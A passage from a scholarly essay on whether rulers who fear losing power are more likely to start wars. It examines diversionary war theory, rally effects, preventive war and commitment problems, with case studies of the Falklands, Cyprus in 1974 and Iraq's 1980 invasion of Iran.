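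Chile's President Aníbal Pinto is a still harder case. In 1878 Chile was in a severe depression, and that December his government angered nationalists by signing a compromise with Argentina over Patagonia. Bolivia then demanded a new tax from a Chilean nitrate company and, when the company refused to pay, prepared to auction its property. Chilean troops occupied the port of Antofagasta on 14 February 1879, the day of the planned auction, and in April Chile declared war on Bolivia and its ally Peru.

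Pinto went to war reluctantly, and it is hard to see the war as his way of destroying opponents. The danger for him was making another unpopular concession, which his rivals could have used against him, and going to war removed that danger. It is also unclear how much he had to fear. Chile had seen revolts in 1851 and 1859, but its presidents had been handing over power lawfully for decades, and Pinto himself did so in 1881. If the worst he expected was a ruined reputation and a hostile congress, his case is one of ordinary politics rather than fear of violent overthrow.

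All of these rulers did fight, so their stories can show how the mechanism might work but not how often.

### What a concession costs a dictator

Pinto's difficulty suggests another way fear could cause war. A leader may be willing to keep the peace but find the concessions it requires too dangerous to make. Alexandre Debs and Goemans developed this idea in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010). In their model, a leader is less willing to make concessions if his hold on power depends heavily on how international disputes turn out and losing power would be dangerous for him.

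The earlier examples valued office at 1, safe retirement at 0, and exile, prison or death at −2. If a concession would lower a dictator's chance of staying in power by ten percentage points, and he will be punished if he falls, his expected loss is 0.1 × 3, or 0.3. If the same concession would lower a democrat's chance by two points, and he can retire safely, his expected loss is 0.02. The dictator therefore needs fifteen times as much compensation to make the same deal. He will hold out for better terms, and the bargaining range may shrink or vanish.

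Losing a war would also endanger the dictator, so the argument implies that he will fight rather than concede only if war gives him a good enough chance of avoiding the loss.

Debs and Goemans compared what happened to leaders after wars to test whether dictators' survival depends more on the results. Such studies measure a leader's hazard, which is the chance that a leader still in power will fall in the next short period. A statistical model estimates a coefficient for each influence on the hazard. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of that coefficient gives the hazard ratio, the factor by which the influence multiplies the hazard. If the coefficient for defeat were 0.7, the ratio would be about 2, and a ruler who normally had a 10 per cent chance of falling within a year would have about a 19 per cent chance after losing a war. A coefficient of −0.7 would roughly halve his hazard, and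 a coefficient of zero would give a ratio of 1, meaning no change.

Debs and Goemans found that the outcome of a war changed dictators' risk of losing power but had no clear effect on that of democratic leaders. This was a surprise because Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson had based much of their explanation of democratic caution on the claim that democratic leaders are the ones who can't survive a defeat. But democracies have lost rather few wars, and an effect can be hard to detect in a small number of cases. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that outcomes matter to dictators than that they don't matter to democratic leaders.

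Dictatorships also differ in how often they start conflicts. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks sorted them by whether other elites could restrain the ruler and whether those elites were civilians or military officers. Civilian regimes with a powerful party, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin, started conflicts about as rarely as democracies did. Military juntas started more, and so did personal dictators such as Saddam Hussein, who had filled the top posts with people who depended on him.

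Weeks's explanation is almost the opposite of the idea that threatened leaders gamble on war. A leader is careful when senior party colleagues can punish him for losing one. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and their complaints included his handling of the Cuban missile crisis. They let him retire on a pension, so even in a dictatorship removal can be mild enough that fear of it restrains a leader. A personal dictator has no colleagues with the power to remove him. Saddam, for example, stayed in power for twelve years after losing the Gulf War in 1991.

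Her findings are compatible with those of Chiozza and Goemans, even though hers point to rulers who feel safe and theirs to rulers who don't. In both cases, defeat makes little difference to the ruler's chance of keeping power. A personal dictator may have a 95 per cent chance at peace and 90 per cent after a defeat, while a general facing a coup may have 10 per cent at peace and 5 per cent after a defeat. Each risks only five percentage points by losing. But the general could greatly improve his chances by winning, whereas the dictator needs some other reason to fight, such as ambition or a poor grasp of the odds. The many conflicts that personal dictators start are therefore not evidence that they are afraid.

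### Measuring fear from outside

None of these studies measures what leaders feared. Chiozza and Goemans estimated each leader's danger from the circumstances of his country and his career. Figures on growth and trade don't capture a mutiny in one regiment or a suspicious car accident, so the estimate may be high for a leader who felt safe and low for one who had just discovered a plot. Random errors would probably make the effect look smaller than it is, but these errors may not be random. Civil war, for instance, raises the danger of a violent overthrow and can also draw in neighbours, so it could produce conflicts that have nothing to do with the ruler's calculations about his own survival.

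The assumption that a leader's age affects the risk of losing office but not conflict directly is also open to question. Chiozza and Goemans wrote in 2003 that they knew of no theory linking a leader's age to conflict. Two years later, Michael Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Allan Stam reported in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* that older leaders were more likely to start and escalate disputes. This probably doesn't explain the 2003 result. If older leaders are both closer to leaving office and more aggressive, ignoring the effect of age on conflict should have made insecurity look more dangerous than it is, but the study found that insecurity made conflict less likely.

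The assumption about borders is more troublesome. The 2003 study assumed that the number of a country's neighbours was unlikely to affect a leader's chance of losing office. But neighbours can shelter exiles, as Tanzania did for Obote. A country with more borders could therefore have both more crises and more rebel invasions, and its rulers could fall because of the invasions rather than the crises. This weakens the finding that a high risk of crisis endangers leaders, but not the finding that endangered leaders start fewer crises.

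When Chiozza and Goemans measured how conflict affects a leader's risk of losing office through a coup or an election, they treated the two risks as independent. But the risks could clearly be related. Officers may not bother to overthrow a president who is about to lose an election, or they may strike early because they expect to dislike the winner.

The book's online appendix includes two tests of the assumption that dropping one kind of exit leaves the estimates for the other unchanged. Chiozza and Goemans describe the results as reassuring, with only a handful of failures in one of the tests. However, a count of their published results shows that the assumption failed 25 of that test's 64 runs, including all ten for rich countries. That count overstates the problem, because many of the runs repeat the same comparison with different estimates for missing economic data, and the test splits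 the leaders at random, so its result can change from one run to the next. The assumption also passed when they tested all leaders together. Still, the estimates for particular kinds of country deserve less confidence than the overall pattern.

Collapsing governments may stop collecting economic statistics, so data could be missing most often when a ruler is in most danger. Chiozza and Goemans filled the gaps by producing five plausible versions of the data and combining the results. This is a standard remedy, but it can't recover what was unusual about a country in the last months before a revolution.

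A leader's temperament may matter as well. *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation Differ for Hawks and Doves* describes a study of leaders from 1919 to 2001 that also allowed removal and conflict to affect each other. Hawks were more likely than doves to start a crisis, but the difference shrank as the likelihood of removal grew. This doesn't by itself show whether hawks become more careful or doves become bolder, and only the second would suggest that fear leads to conflict. When conditions such as a territorial dispute made a crisis likely, doves were also more likely than hawks to lose power, which may give a threatened dove a reason to act like a hawk.

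Because the 2003 study compared individual leaders rather than pairs of countries, it also had to leave out much about the countries' possible opponents, including the balance of forces between a leader and a particular enemy. Two rulers with the same fear of a coup would look alike in its data even if one had a weak neighbour and the other bordered a superpower.

Fear of a coup can also make an army worse at fighting. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge describes how rulers who distrust their officers promote them for loyalty, limit their training and divide their commands. Such a ruler may want a war more than a secure ruler would, but be less likely to win it. The statistics combine both effects, so a modest rise in crises could mean that fear has only a weak effect on leaders' willingness to fight, or that it has a strong effect partly offset by the weakness of their armies.

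The figures of 8.1 and 13.6 per cent are chances of starting a crisis, not a war. A leader who only wants to get unreliable regiments away from the capital may be content with a border incident and may think he can stop there. Amin offered to withdraw from the land he had seized if Tanzania promised not to invade or support his exiled opponents, but Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, refused.

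## War as a diversion from unrest at home

A diversionary war is one that a ruler starts to rally support at home or to draw attention away from domestic trouble. It has to change what strikers, marchers or voters think of him, whereas a ruler who fears his own officers may want a war because it sends them away from the capital. The idea of diversionary war is at least as old as Shakespeare, whose dying Henry IV advises his son "to busy giddy minds with foreign quarrels".

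In this theory, a leader facing unrest at home finds or invents a quarrel abroad. The public responds with a rally effect, a rise in support for a leader during an international crisis. That support must last long enough to keep him in power. Unlike a leader gambling for resurrection, he may benefit before anyone has won, because the crisis itself raises his support. The theory also requires public opinion to matter to his survival, which is far from certain in a dictatorship.

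### How big rallies are, and how long they last

Most measurements of the rally effect come from the United States, where pollsters have asked the same question about presidential approval for decades. *The “Rally-'Round-the-Flag” Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force* (Murray 2017) reviews this research. Early studies put the typical rally at 5 to 7 percentage points, but they relied on famous crises, and some crises are famous partly because the public reacted to them. The effect shrank when researchers used lists of events that others had compiled for other purposes.

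| Events studied | Period | Average change in the president's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Major deployments without combat | 1950–84 | 0 points |
| Well-publicised deployments during a crisis | 1950–84 | 2 to 3 points |
| 41 international crises | 1950–85 | 1.4 points |
| Military disputes during a crisis, with no war already under way | 1933–92 | about 3.5 points |

A gain of 1.4 points would still leave a president with 40 per cent approval unpopular. William Baker and John Oneal, who produced the figure of 3.5, thought a president could expect to gain at most 5 points, even in the best conditions. Only full-scale wars, about 2 per cent of their cases, reliably produced large rallies.

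The averages also obscure cases in which approval fell. Lyndon Johnson's approval dropped after North Korea seized the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968, while Gerald Ford's rose after Cambodia seized the *Mayaguez* in 1975. The political scientist Richard Brody attributed the difference to how opposition politicians responded. In his account, the president controls most of the information early in a crisis, so his opponents often keep quiet, the news becomes unusually favourable and the public follows it. If they keep criticising him, there is no rally. Patriotism seems to matter more in the largest shocks. During the Gulf War of 1991, for example, Americans also thought better of Congress and even of the economy.

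The leaders who most need a rally may be the least likely to get one. Brody's explanation suggests this, because a leader in trouble probably already faces loud criticism from his opponents. Michael Colaresi has argued that the public is also less willing to rally behind a president with an obvious motive for creating a crisis, such as a scandal or an approaching election.

Even large rallies in approval fade. In Gallup's polls, George W. Bush's approval rose from 51 to 90 per cent within two weeks of the attacks of September 2001, but had fallen below 60 per cent by January 2003. His father reached 89 per cent at the end of the Gulf War and lost the next election twenty months later. Murray concludes that presidents have little reason to create crises for political gain, because small crises bring them little benefit, and wars are hard to control and can become very unpopular.

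That conclusion may not extend to dictators. An American president needs a rally that lasts until the next election, but a ruler facing a revolution might be satisfied with one that gets him through a dangerous month. He can also use the police to discourage criticism. This is hard to test because honest polls are rare in dictatorships.

If unrest pushes leaders towards aggression because unhappy citizens demand it, discontented people should have different views on foreign policy from other people. Alkon and Logan (2025), in *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?*, looked for this difference in a survey in China, using the coronavirus pandemic as one source of discontent, and found no sign of it. A leader could still create a crisis without public demand for one.

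### Why the statistics disagree

*The Dependent Variable of the Domestic-External Conflict Relationship* (Heldt 1997) found that almost 35 years of systematic research had produced no convincing evidence that trouble at home leads to the use of armed force, as opposed to milder acts such as diplomatic protests. Twenty years later the results were still contradictory. Some of the American studies in Murray's review link the use of force to low approval ratings or approaching elections, and others find no link. A weak economy predicts the use of force somewhat more consistently, but not in every study.

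Researchers disagree partly because they measure domestic trouble differently. *Domestic Discontent and the External Use of Force* measures a president's support within his own party, on the grounds that a leader worries most about losing the people who keep him in office. It reports strong support for the theory in the United States between 1953 and 1976, though the version it tests predicts diversion by means short of war. Foster (2017), in *Inter Arma Silent Leges?*, uses terrorism inside democracies, which he thinks a liberal government can't end by repression. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, uses vulnerability to a coup, which makes the army the audience rather than the public. He argues that authoritarian rulers lose their incentive for diversion as they improve their armies' finances.

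Leaders can lose office by regular means, as a president might when his party deserts him, or by force, as in a coup. Chiozza and Goemans found that these two risks have opposite effects on whether leaders start crises, so a measure that combines them could easily show no effect.

A leader also needs something to fight about. *Contentious Issues as Opportunities for Diversionary Behavior* criticises most earlier studies for ignoring whether a country had an open dispute over land, sea or a river. An unpopular government without such a dispute will probably stay at peace, and a study that ignores disputes will count that as evidence that unpopularity doesn't lead to war.

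Foreign governments can see when a leader is in trouble at home and avoid disputes with him, which can hide the effect of his troubles on his readiness to fight. Suppose a secure leader would fight over one in ten quarrels and a troubled leader over two in ten. If each has ten quarrels, but other governments settle five of their quarrels with the troubled leader before they escalate, each leader will start one fight on average, even though the troubled leader is twice as ready to fight. *Domestic Political Problems and Strategic Engagement* argues that very strong states, and states with problems of their own, will not bother to avoid a troubled leader. Its tests, covering 1946 to 2000, are consistent with that.

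*The House Is On Fire, Should We Go To War?*, from Peace Science Digest, summarises a finding by Haynes that leaders facing riots, strikes and demonstrations were more likely to pick conflicts with stronger states, and did not favour traditional enemies or nearby countries. Haynes infers that they wanted to prove their competence, which is closer to gambling for resurrection than to rallying the public against a hated foreigner. But if weak states avoid disputes with a troubled leader and strong ones don't, his conflicts will mostly be with strong states whatever his motive.

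The risk of conflict may not rise steadily with unrest. A study published in 2024 found that the risk was highest when unrest was moderate. That is plausible, since a government can ignore a few small protests, while one facing an uprising needs its soldiers at home. Suppose the yearly chance of conflict is 2 per cent when a country is calm, 6 per cent during moderate unrest and 2 per cent during severe unrest. A test for a straight-line relationship between unrest and conflict would find no effect.

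Some of the best evidence for diversion comes from a war that had already started. *Diversionary Escalation* uses 1.8 million incidents that international monitors recorded in eastern Ukraine between 2015 and 2022, and finds that the Russian government used violence by its separatist proxies to divert attention from protests in Russia. The Harris School of Public Policy's *Protest Proxy War* describes how the researchers combined these records with evidence from Russian state media. This is a better test than counting a country's disputes each year, because the data are more detailed and Russia always had a conflict it could escalate. But escalating a proxy war takes far fewer resources and carries much less risk than starting a war, so the result doesn't show that protest could have caused the full-scale invasion of February 2022.

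### The Falklands, 1982

The standard example of a diversionary war is Argentina's 1982 seizure of the Falkland Islands (the Malvinas to Argentines). Britain had expelled Argentine settlers from the islands in 1833, and Argentina had never given up its claim. A military junta had ruled Argentina for six years by the time of the seizure. Its members were General Leopoldo Galtieri (also the president), Admiral Jorge Anaya and the air force commander, Basilio Lami Dozo.

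At first glance, Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands looks like a strong case of diversion from unrest at home. *Time* magazine put Argentine inflation at about 130 per cent. On 30 March the government violently broke up a union demonstration in Buenos Aires. Three days later Argentine troops landed on the islands, and cheering crowds filled the streets.

However, the invasion fleet had left port on 28 March, before the demonstration. *The Origins of the South Atlantic War* (Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen, 2001) points out that Anaya had asked in December 1981 for an invasion plan. In the first week of January, the junta decided to invade if the talks with Britain due in February failed. The planners first had July in mind, then May. They made the date earlier still after Argentine scrap-metal workers caused a diplomatic incident on the British island of South Georgia in March,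 because they feared that British ships would reach the area first.

*The Limits of Diversion* (Fravel 2010) tests diversionary war theory on two cases it should easily explain, the Falklands War and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus, and finds surprisingly little support in either. *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?* (Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino 2019) reaches the same conclusion about the Falklands using documents that Argentina declassified in 2012. These include secret, sworn testimony that all three junta members gave to an official commission within a year of the war. The commission's chairman, General Benjamín Rattenbach, asked witnesses directly whether the war had been meant as a diversion.

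#### How worried was the junta?

Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen argue that the junta did not need to be popular. Its security forces had kidnapped and tortured at least 7,840 people, and perhaps as many as 30,000, and most survivors were too frightened to organise. Schenoni and colleagues add that Galtieri, who became president on 22 December 1981, still faced little opposition when the junta made its decision.

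Argentina's junta was already insecure before the March 1982 demonstration. In July 1981 unions had called a general strike, and the main political parties had formed an alliance to demand elections. The economy was shrinking, and the officers had recently removed Galtieri's predecessor, Roberto Viola, after less than nine months. Planning for the invasion began before the demonstration, so the invasion could not have been a response to it, but the junta may still have intended it as protection against unrest it expected later.

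The lack of any publicity campaign is better evidence against diversion. The economy minister learned of the landing on the morning it happened. The interior minister learned of it a few hours beforehand, when he came to discuss the unions, and Galtieri complained about his timing and told him to keep the secret. The intelligence secretary, who had the best means of influencing the public, also found out only that night. Secrecy was necessary for a surprise attack, and the earlier date left less time to prepare. Still, a government that wanted a war mainly for its effect on the public would probably have thought about how to present it.

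Schenoni and colleagues also argue that the regime had been just as aggressive when it was popular. In December 1978, when the economy was recovering and Argentina was the football world champion, it sent a fleet to seize disputed islands from Chile. A storm halted the operation, and the Pope's mediation then prevented a war. This example is strong, but two of their others are weaker. An Argentine destroyer fired across the bow of a British research ship in February 1976, but that was a month before the coup, under a civilian government that was falling apart. And when the navy proposed taking the Falklands in 1978, while the regime was popular, the other two junta members voted against it. Their successors accepted the plan when times were harder.

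Internal military politics may explain the change. According to recent historical work cited by Schenoni and colleagues, Galtieri agreed to the invasion in return for the navy's support for his presidency. If so, his desire for office helped cause the war, but he sought the support of an admiral rather than the public.

#### What it expected Britain to do

A war works best as a diversion if victory comes with few losses, so it matters whether the junta thought Britain would fight. According to Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen, the junta assumed that Britain would probably accept the loss of the islands once Argentine troops were ashore. On 26 March, Galtieri told the foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, that Argentina would never fight Britain. He had told the general who was to govern the islands that the invading force would leave by the end of the year.

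Schenoni and colleagues reply that the junta knew to expect a British military response. At least six intelligence reports between 1979 and 1981 had warned of a substantial one, and a staff paper of 23 March 1982 listed six possible responses, ranging from none to a large task force. No witness told the commission that he had thought Argentina could win a war against Britain. Lami Dozo asked, "How could we even think of a military confrontation?"

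He may also have asked his question because he had never expected to fight. Commanders sometimes disbelieve the warnings they receive, and listing a task force as a possibility doesn't mean the planners expected one to sail. The testimony is also less reliable because the witnesses gave it after a defeat, to a commission that was assigning blame. Planners had good reason to remember their warnings, and nobody had reason to admit that he had sent conscripts to war to make the government more popular. The planning papers written before the landing are more reliable. They show that the junta knew a British attack was possible, but not how likely its members thought it was.

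After Britain announced on 3 April that its fleet would sail, it was much harder for the junta to misjudge whether Britain would fight. President Reagan had already telephoned Galtieri to warn him. The fleet took weeks to arrive, and in that time the junta turned down several proposals that would have been better for Argentina than defeat.

Margaret Thatcher and the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, thought the junta had trapped itself by encouraging public enthusiasm. The enthusiasm was greater than anyone had expected. Saúl Ubaldini, a union leader jailed after the demonstration of 30 March, offered to lead a union delegation to the islands. Even the Mothers of the Plaza de Mayo, whose children the regime had abducted, joined in the flag-waving.

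Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen argue that the junta could still have backed down. Vice-Admiral Juan José Lombardo told sailors on 14 April that Argentina would have to give something up to get an agreement. They also think that Anaya and Lami Dozo could have withdrawn from the islands and let Galtieri take the blame. But Lombardo's speech shows only that one admiral wanted a compromise, and the crowds might not have forgiven one. Before the landing, Argentina could have kept negotiating with little political damage, but afterwards the junta would have had to give up islands whose capture the whole country was celebrating. The rally effect may therefore better explain why the junta stayed than why it invaded.

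#### Other explanations

Schenoni and colleagues prefer an explanation based on prospect theory, in which people take risks to escape a loss. Argentina's economy had fallen from eighth to twenty-second in the world between 1960 and 1980, and its schools taught that neighbours and empires had stripped the country of territory. The junta had also bought expensive ships and aircraft that it wanted to use before they were out of date. In January only about ten people, all officers, knew of the invasion plan. Galtieri excluded the defence minister because he was a civilian, which left few people to question the officers' assumptions.

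This gives a convincing picture of how the officers thought, but it doesn't explain why they acted in 1982, since the decline had lasted decades and the loss dated from 1833. Galtieri's arrival and his bargain with the navy can explain the timing. Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen put more weight on Britain's shrinking military advantage and on the inability of civilians to restrain Argentina's armed forces. They recognise that their account also has a problem with timing, because Britain had announced further naval cuts for later in 1982 and a patient junta would have waited for them. Lisińska's *Nationalism and Dictatorship* adds the nationalism of the armed forces as a third factor, alongside the economy and the lack of democracy.

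Diversion may still have been a secondary motive, and Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen allow that the junta may have made "an incidental diversionary calculation". There is much weaker evidence that Argentina would have stayed at peace if its rulers had been popular.

### When a government can't afford the alternatives

Oakes (2006), in *Diversionary War and Argentina's Invasion of the Falkland Islands*, defends a version of the diversionary explanation. She argues that researchers should consider a government's other options for dealing with unrest. It can make reforms or repress its opponents, but both cost money. A state with low extractive capacity, meaning a limited ability to raise resources from its own society, may be unable to pay for either. It may then turn to war even if it doesn't expect war to rally much public support, because its other options are worse.

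This would explain why a government might start a war for a small or brief rise in support. It would also help explain the mixed statistics, since the same level of unrest would lead to reform in a rich country and war in a poor one. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Diversionary War*, a review of Oakes's 2012 book, describes her hypotheses that rich and poor states are equally likely to stage diversionary spectacles and that poor ones are more likely to go as far as war.

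The argument fits Argentina less clearly. The junta repressed the demonstration of 30 March, which Schenoni and colleagues take as proof that repression was still available. This need not refute Oakes's argument, because breaking up one march costs much less than repressing a country through a long recession. The junta's military budget, as much as 4 per cent of national income, is harder to reconcile with poverty. The junta could have spent some of that money in other ways if the officers had been willing to give up their ships. The dates are also a problem, because Oakes's argument requires the government to have been facing or expecting serious unrest in January.

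Governments can sometimes combine these options. A summary of the Ukraine research by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes Russia as using diversion, repression and disinformation together. Russia was clearly able to use repression, so governments sometimes turn to diversion even when they have alternatives. A lack of alternatives may still be necessary for more dangerous kinds of diversion, since Russia was escalating a proxy conflict at fairly low risk.

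### Cyprus, 1974

Greece and Turkey both used force in Cyprus in July 1974, but their governments had very different reasons to worry about their survival. Greece had been under military rule since 1967. Students rose against the regime in November 1973, and within days Brigadier Dimitrios Ioannidis had overthrown its leader and taken control from behind the scenes. On 15 July 1974, Greek officers in the Cypriot National Guard deposed the president of Cyprus, Archbishop Makarios. Uniting Cyprus with Greece would have given a hated government a nationalist triumph. But Ioannidis also had a more immediate quarrel with Makarios, who had just demanded that Greece withdraw those officers.

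Turkey invaded five days later. Its prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, led a fragile coalition, but losing office when a coalition falls is a regular removal and seldom dangerous for the leader. He also had a strong foreign reason to act. The new president in Cyprus, Nikos Sampson, was notorious for his attacks on the island's Turkish minority, and union with Greece suddenly looked likely. Before invading, Ecevit flew to London to ask Britain to intervene jointly, which a leader who mainly wanted a triumph of his own would be unlikely to do. Fravel's finding against diversion concerns this invasion and is easy to accept, but the Greek coup is a better candidate for diversion.

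### What happened to the rulers

According to the review of her book, Oakes concludes that diversionary wars increase domestic unrest in the long run. That may overstate the wars' effect, because governments that try diversion are already in trouble and some would have faced more unrest anyway. But the rulers of 1974 and 1982 gained very little from their gambles.

The Greek regime ordered a general mobilisation against Turkey, found that its army was unfit to fight, and gave up power on 23 July, eight days after the coup in Cyprus. A Greek court later sentenced Ioannidis to life imprisonment for his part in the 1967 seizure of power, and he was still a prisoner when he died in 2010. Ecevit won the war and became a national hero. He resigned that September, hoping for an early election, but the other parties refused to hold one, and by the following spring his rivals were in government.

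Galtieri fell within days of the Argentine surrender on 14 June 1982, and the armed forces gave up power after elections the next year. A military court imprisoned all three junta members for mishandling the war, and they remained in custody until President Carlos Menem pardoned them in 1989. Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen cite research on Argentina's return to democracy suggesting that the military would probably have stayed in power without the defeat. If that is right, the junta had much to lose by fighting, and the war brought down a regime that could have survived the unrest.

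## War to stop a foreign power from endangering the regime

The Argentine and Greek juntas' troubles began at home, but a ruler may also face a growing danger from abroad, such as a neighbour that is arming or a revolutionary government that urges his subjects to rise. He may then choose preventive war, meaning a war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Dale Copeland presents the broadest version of this idea in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), where he argues that great powers mostly start major wars when they are still strong but expect a steep decline that they can't reverse.

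In Copeland's account, leaders fear for their country, so a ruler with no enemies at home would make the same choice. To show that fear for the regime mattered, a historian has to find something about the war that the danger to the country doesn't explain.

Decline alone doesn't explain a war either. Fearon points out that a rising state doesn't want to be attacked while it is weak, so it has good reason to offer concessions now and later. The puzzle is why the declining state would turn them down.

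### What a rising rival can promise

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell works out how much a rising rival can credibly offer. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 1 a year for ten years. The declining country has a 0.6 chance of winning all of it in a war this year, but only a 0.1 chance next year. Each side would lose 0.3 by fighting, so war now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.3, or 5.7, to the declining country.

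Both sides would prefer a peaceful division to war now if it gave the declining country 6 and its rival 4 over the ten years, since war now is worth only 3.7 to the rival. But next year the rival could fight for the remaining nine years of the prize and expect 0.9 × 9 − 0.3, or 7.8. It won't settle for less than that, whatever it has promised, so it will leave the declining country at most 1.2. Even if the rival hands over the whole prize this year, its best believable offer is worth only 2.2, so the declining country attacks.

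Smaller shifts in power are less dangerous. If the chance of winning fell only from 0.6 to 0.5, the rival could credibly offer 5.8, just enough to prevent the war. Slow shifts are also safer. If the chance fell by 0.05 a year, the rival could keep the peace by handing over everything at first and less each year. And if each side's losses from fighting exceeded about 2, a deal would be possible even with the sudden fall to 0.1.

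Powell gives a general rule for patient countries in a dispute with no end date. If war destroys a share d of the prize, bargaining breaks down when the chance of winning shifts by more than d / (1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, bargaining breaks down only when the sudden shift is more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough. A concession can cause such a shift, for example when the land a country gives up includes the mountain pass that protects the rest.

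Better information doesn't solve this problem. Powell's example is Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote a few days before the war that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

Powell also describes how war can start without any shift in power, because deterrence can cost more than fighting. Two countries may be able to deter each other indefinitely, but if their armies together consume 12 per cent of all their resources every year and a war would destroy 10 per cent, at least one of them would do better to fight and disarm afterwards. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote that the cost of permanent deterrence might "drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government",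 though the United States went on to pay that cost without either happening.

It is less clear how often the conditions for preventive war arise. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Nuno Monteiro summarises an argument he made with Alexandre Debs that economic growth rarely changes the balance of power quickly enough to prompt such a war. Most large, fast shifts come from military programmes, which a state can choose not to start. If its enemies could see exactly what it was doing, it would expect an attack and hold back, so a preventive war over such a programme requires some uncertainty about whether the programme exists. These claims are hard to test statistically. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* notes that the theory concerns the power leaders expect their rivals to have, while the usual data measure the power those rivals already have.

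### When the ruler doesn't expect to be there

The example so far has assumed that the declining country collects its concessions for ten years. Suppose instead that its ruler expects the stronger rival to have him overthrown next year. Only this year's concession is worth anything to him, so peace is worth 1. If a victory would keep him in power for the decade, war is still worth 5.7.

If the chance of winning drops from 0.6 to 0.1, the ruler would attack even if his position were secure, so his fear of losing power doesn't help explain the war. That fear matters when the drop is small. If the chance drops only to 0.5, a secure ruler keeps the peace because he can get 5.8 from it. A ruler who expects to lose power next year still gets only 1 from peace, so he goes to war even though his country doesn't need to.

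The rival could promise to leave the ruler in place, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it was stronger. Breaking the promise might also take little effort and be easy to deny, since money and weapons for his opponents can cross a border secretly. Some dangers are outside the rival's control. For example, a revolutionary government's success could still inspire the ruler's subjects to revolt after it stopped its broadcasts.

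Powell has a related model in which the failed bargain is between factions within a state. Suppose the state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the prize. The country as a whole would accept 54 per cent of the prize instead of fighting, and its rival would concede up to 64 per cent. But the faction in power keeps four fifths of whatever the state gets, and gives the other faction one fifth to prevent a revolt. If the rulers have a 20 per cent chance of keeping power in peacetime and an 80 per cent chance after a victory, they will demand about 115 per cent of the prize, so no division of it would satisfy them. If victory did not improve their chances, they would accept 54 per cent. The opposition would gain by promising the rulers a bigger share at home in return for peace, but it could break that promise once in power.

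Japan's leaders had a problem of this kind in 1941, when the United States had cut off their oil and wanted their troops out of China. Naval officers murdered a prime minister in 1932, and in February 1936 rebel soldiers occupied central Tokyo and killed two former prime ministers. A government that abandoned China could expect more such violence. Emperor Hirohito said in 1946 that vetoing the war would have caused a violent uprising and might have endangered his own life. He had a motive for saying so, since the Allies were preparing to try Japan's wartime leaders. The officers also wanted to keep the monarchy, so they threatened particular leaders more than the regime. Fear of them helps explain why Japan's leaders found it so hard to offer a withdrawal. But the embargo would have brought the navy to a halt within about two years, so even a government with obedient officers might have gone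 to war.

### Iraq's attack on Iran, 1980

Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980, after Iran's new government had openly called on Iraqis to overthrow the ruling Ba'th Party. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini had taken power in Iran in February 1979, and Saddam Hussein had become president of Iraq that July. The Ba'th Party's leaders were mostly Sunni, while most Iraqis were Shi'i. In April 1980 a militant tried to kill Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam's closest colleagues. A few days later, Iraq executed Muhammad Baqir al-Sadr, the country's most prominent Shi'i activist cleric.

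Gregory Gause, in *The International Relations of the Persian Gulf*, argues that fear for the regime best explains this decision and the later one to invade Kuwait. He thinks Gulf rulers worry less about the balance of armies than about neighbours who can stir up their subjects, because sectarian and ethnic loyalties cross borders. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Devil Made Him Do It* summarises an earlier article in which Gause based his argument on timing. Saddam thought he could win both wars, but he had had similar grounds for confidence before. Shortly before each attack, however, he had come to believe that foreigners were working against him inside Iraq. Nelson (2018), in *Revolution and War*, also concludes that Saddam attacked Iran more from fear that its revolution would spread than from hope of gain.

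The timing of Iraq's 1980 invasion is weaker evidence than it seems that Saddam was protecting his regime, because the military opportunity had also improved. In the summer of 1979 his advisers warned him not to let Iran drag him into a war, and he agreed. By September 1980 the hostage crisis had cut Iran off from American spare parts, and a failed coup in July had led to a new purge of its officers. Iran also had nearly three times Iraq's population and would probably recover. Even an Iraqi president whose regime was perfectly secure, if he wanted Iranian territory, would have seen that autumn as a good and perhaps final chance to take it.

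Iraq certainly had territory to gain. In the 1975 Algiers Agreement, it accepted a border down the middle of the Shatt al-Arab, the river that carries its shipping to the Gulf, and in return the Shah of Iran stopped supporting a Kurdish revolt in Iraq. Pipes argues in *A Border Adrift* that this border dispute caused the war and that worries about a Shi'i rebellion barely affected the decision.

Iraqi records captured in 2003 partly support his view. The Wilson Center's *Saddam Hussein and His Advisers Discussing Iraq's Decision to Go to War* (1980) is a transcript of a meeting on 16 September, six days before the invasion. Iraqi troops had just taken about 250 square kilometres along the border, and Saddam wanted the river next. He told his colleagues that Iraq would take its land back from anyone, whether the Shah or Khomeini, even if the Iranian government had done nothing to provoke it.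 He said he was not looking for a legal reason, though one would be useful abroad. His deputy, Izzat al-Duri, called it "a historical chance" and thought the job would be harder at any other time.

One worried participant, identified in the transcript as Ali Abu Hassan, did most of the talking about Iran's plans against the regime. He reminded the others that Khomeini had promised to liberate Iraq and would rather die than give up land to it. He also mentioned Iran's determination to destabilize Iraq, but the conversation moved on to Israel and the United States.

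This is better evidence of opportunism than of an absence of fear. Saddam was presenting a plan to party leaders, some of them from other Arab countries, and was unlikely to tell them that Khomeini might bring him down. His statement that he would have taken the land anyway is harder to discount, although it too may have been bravado.

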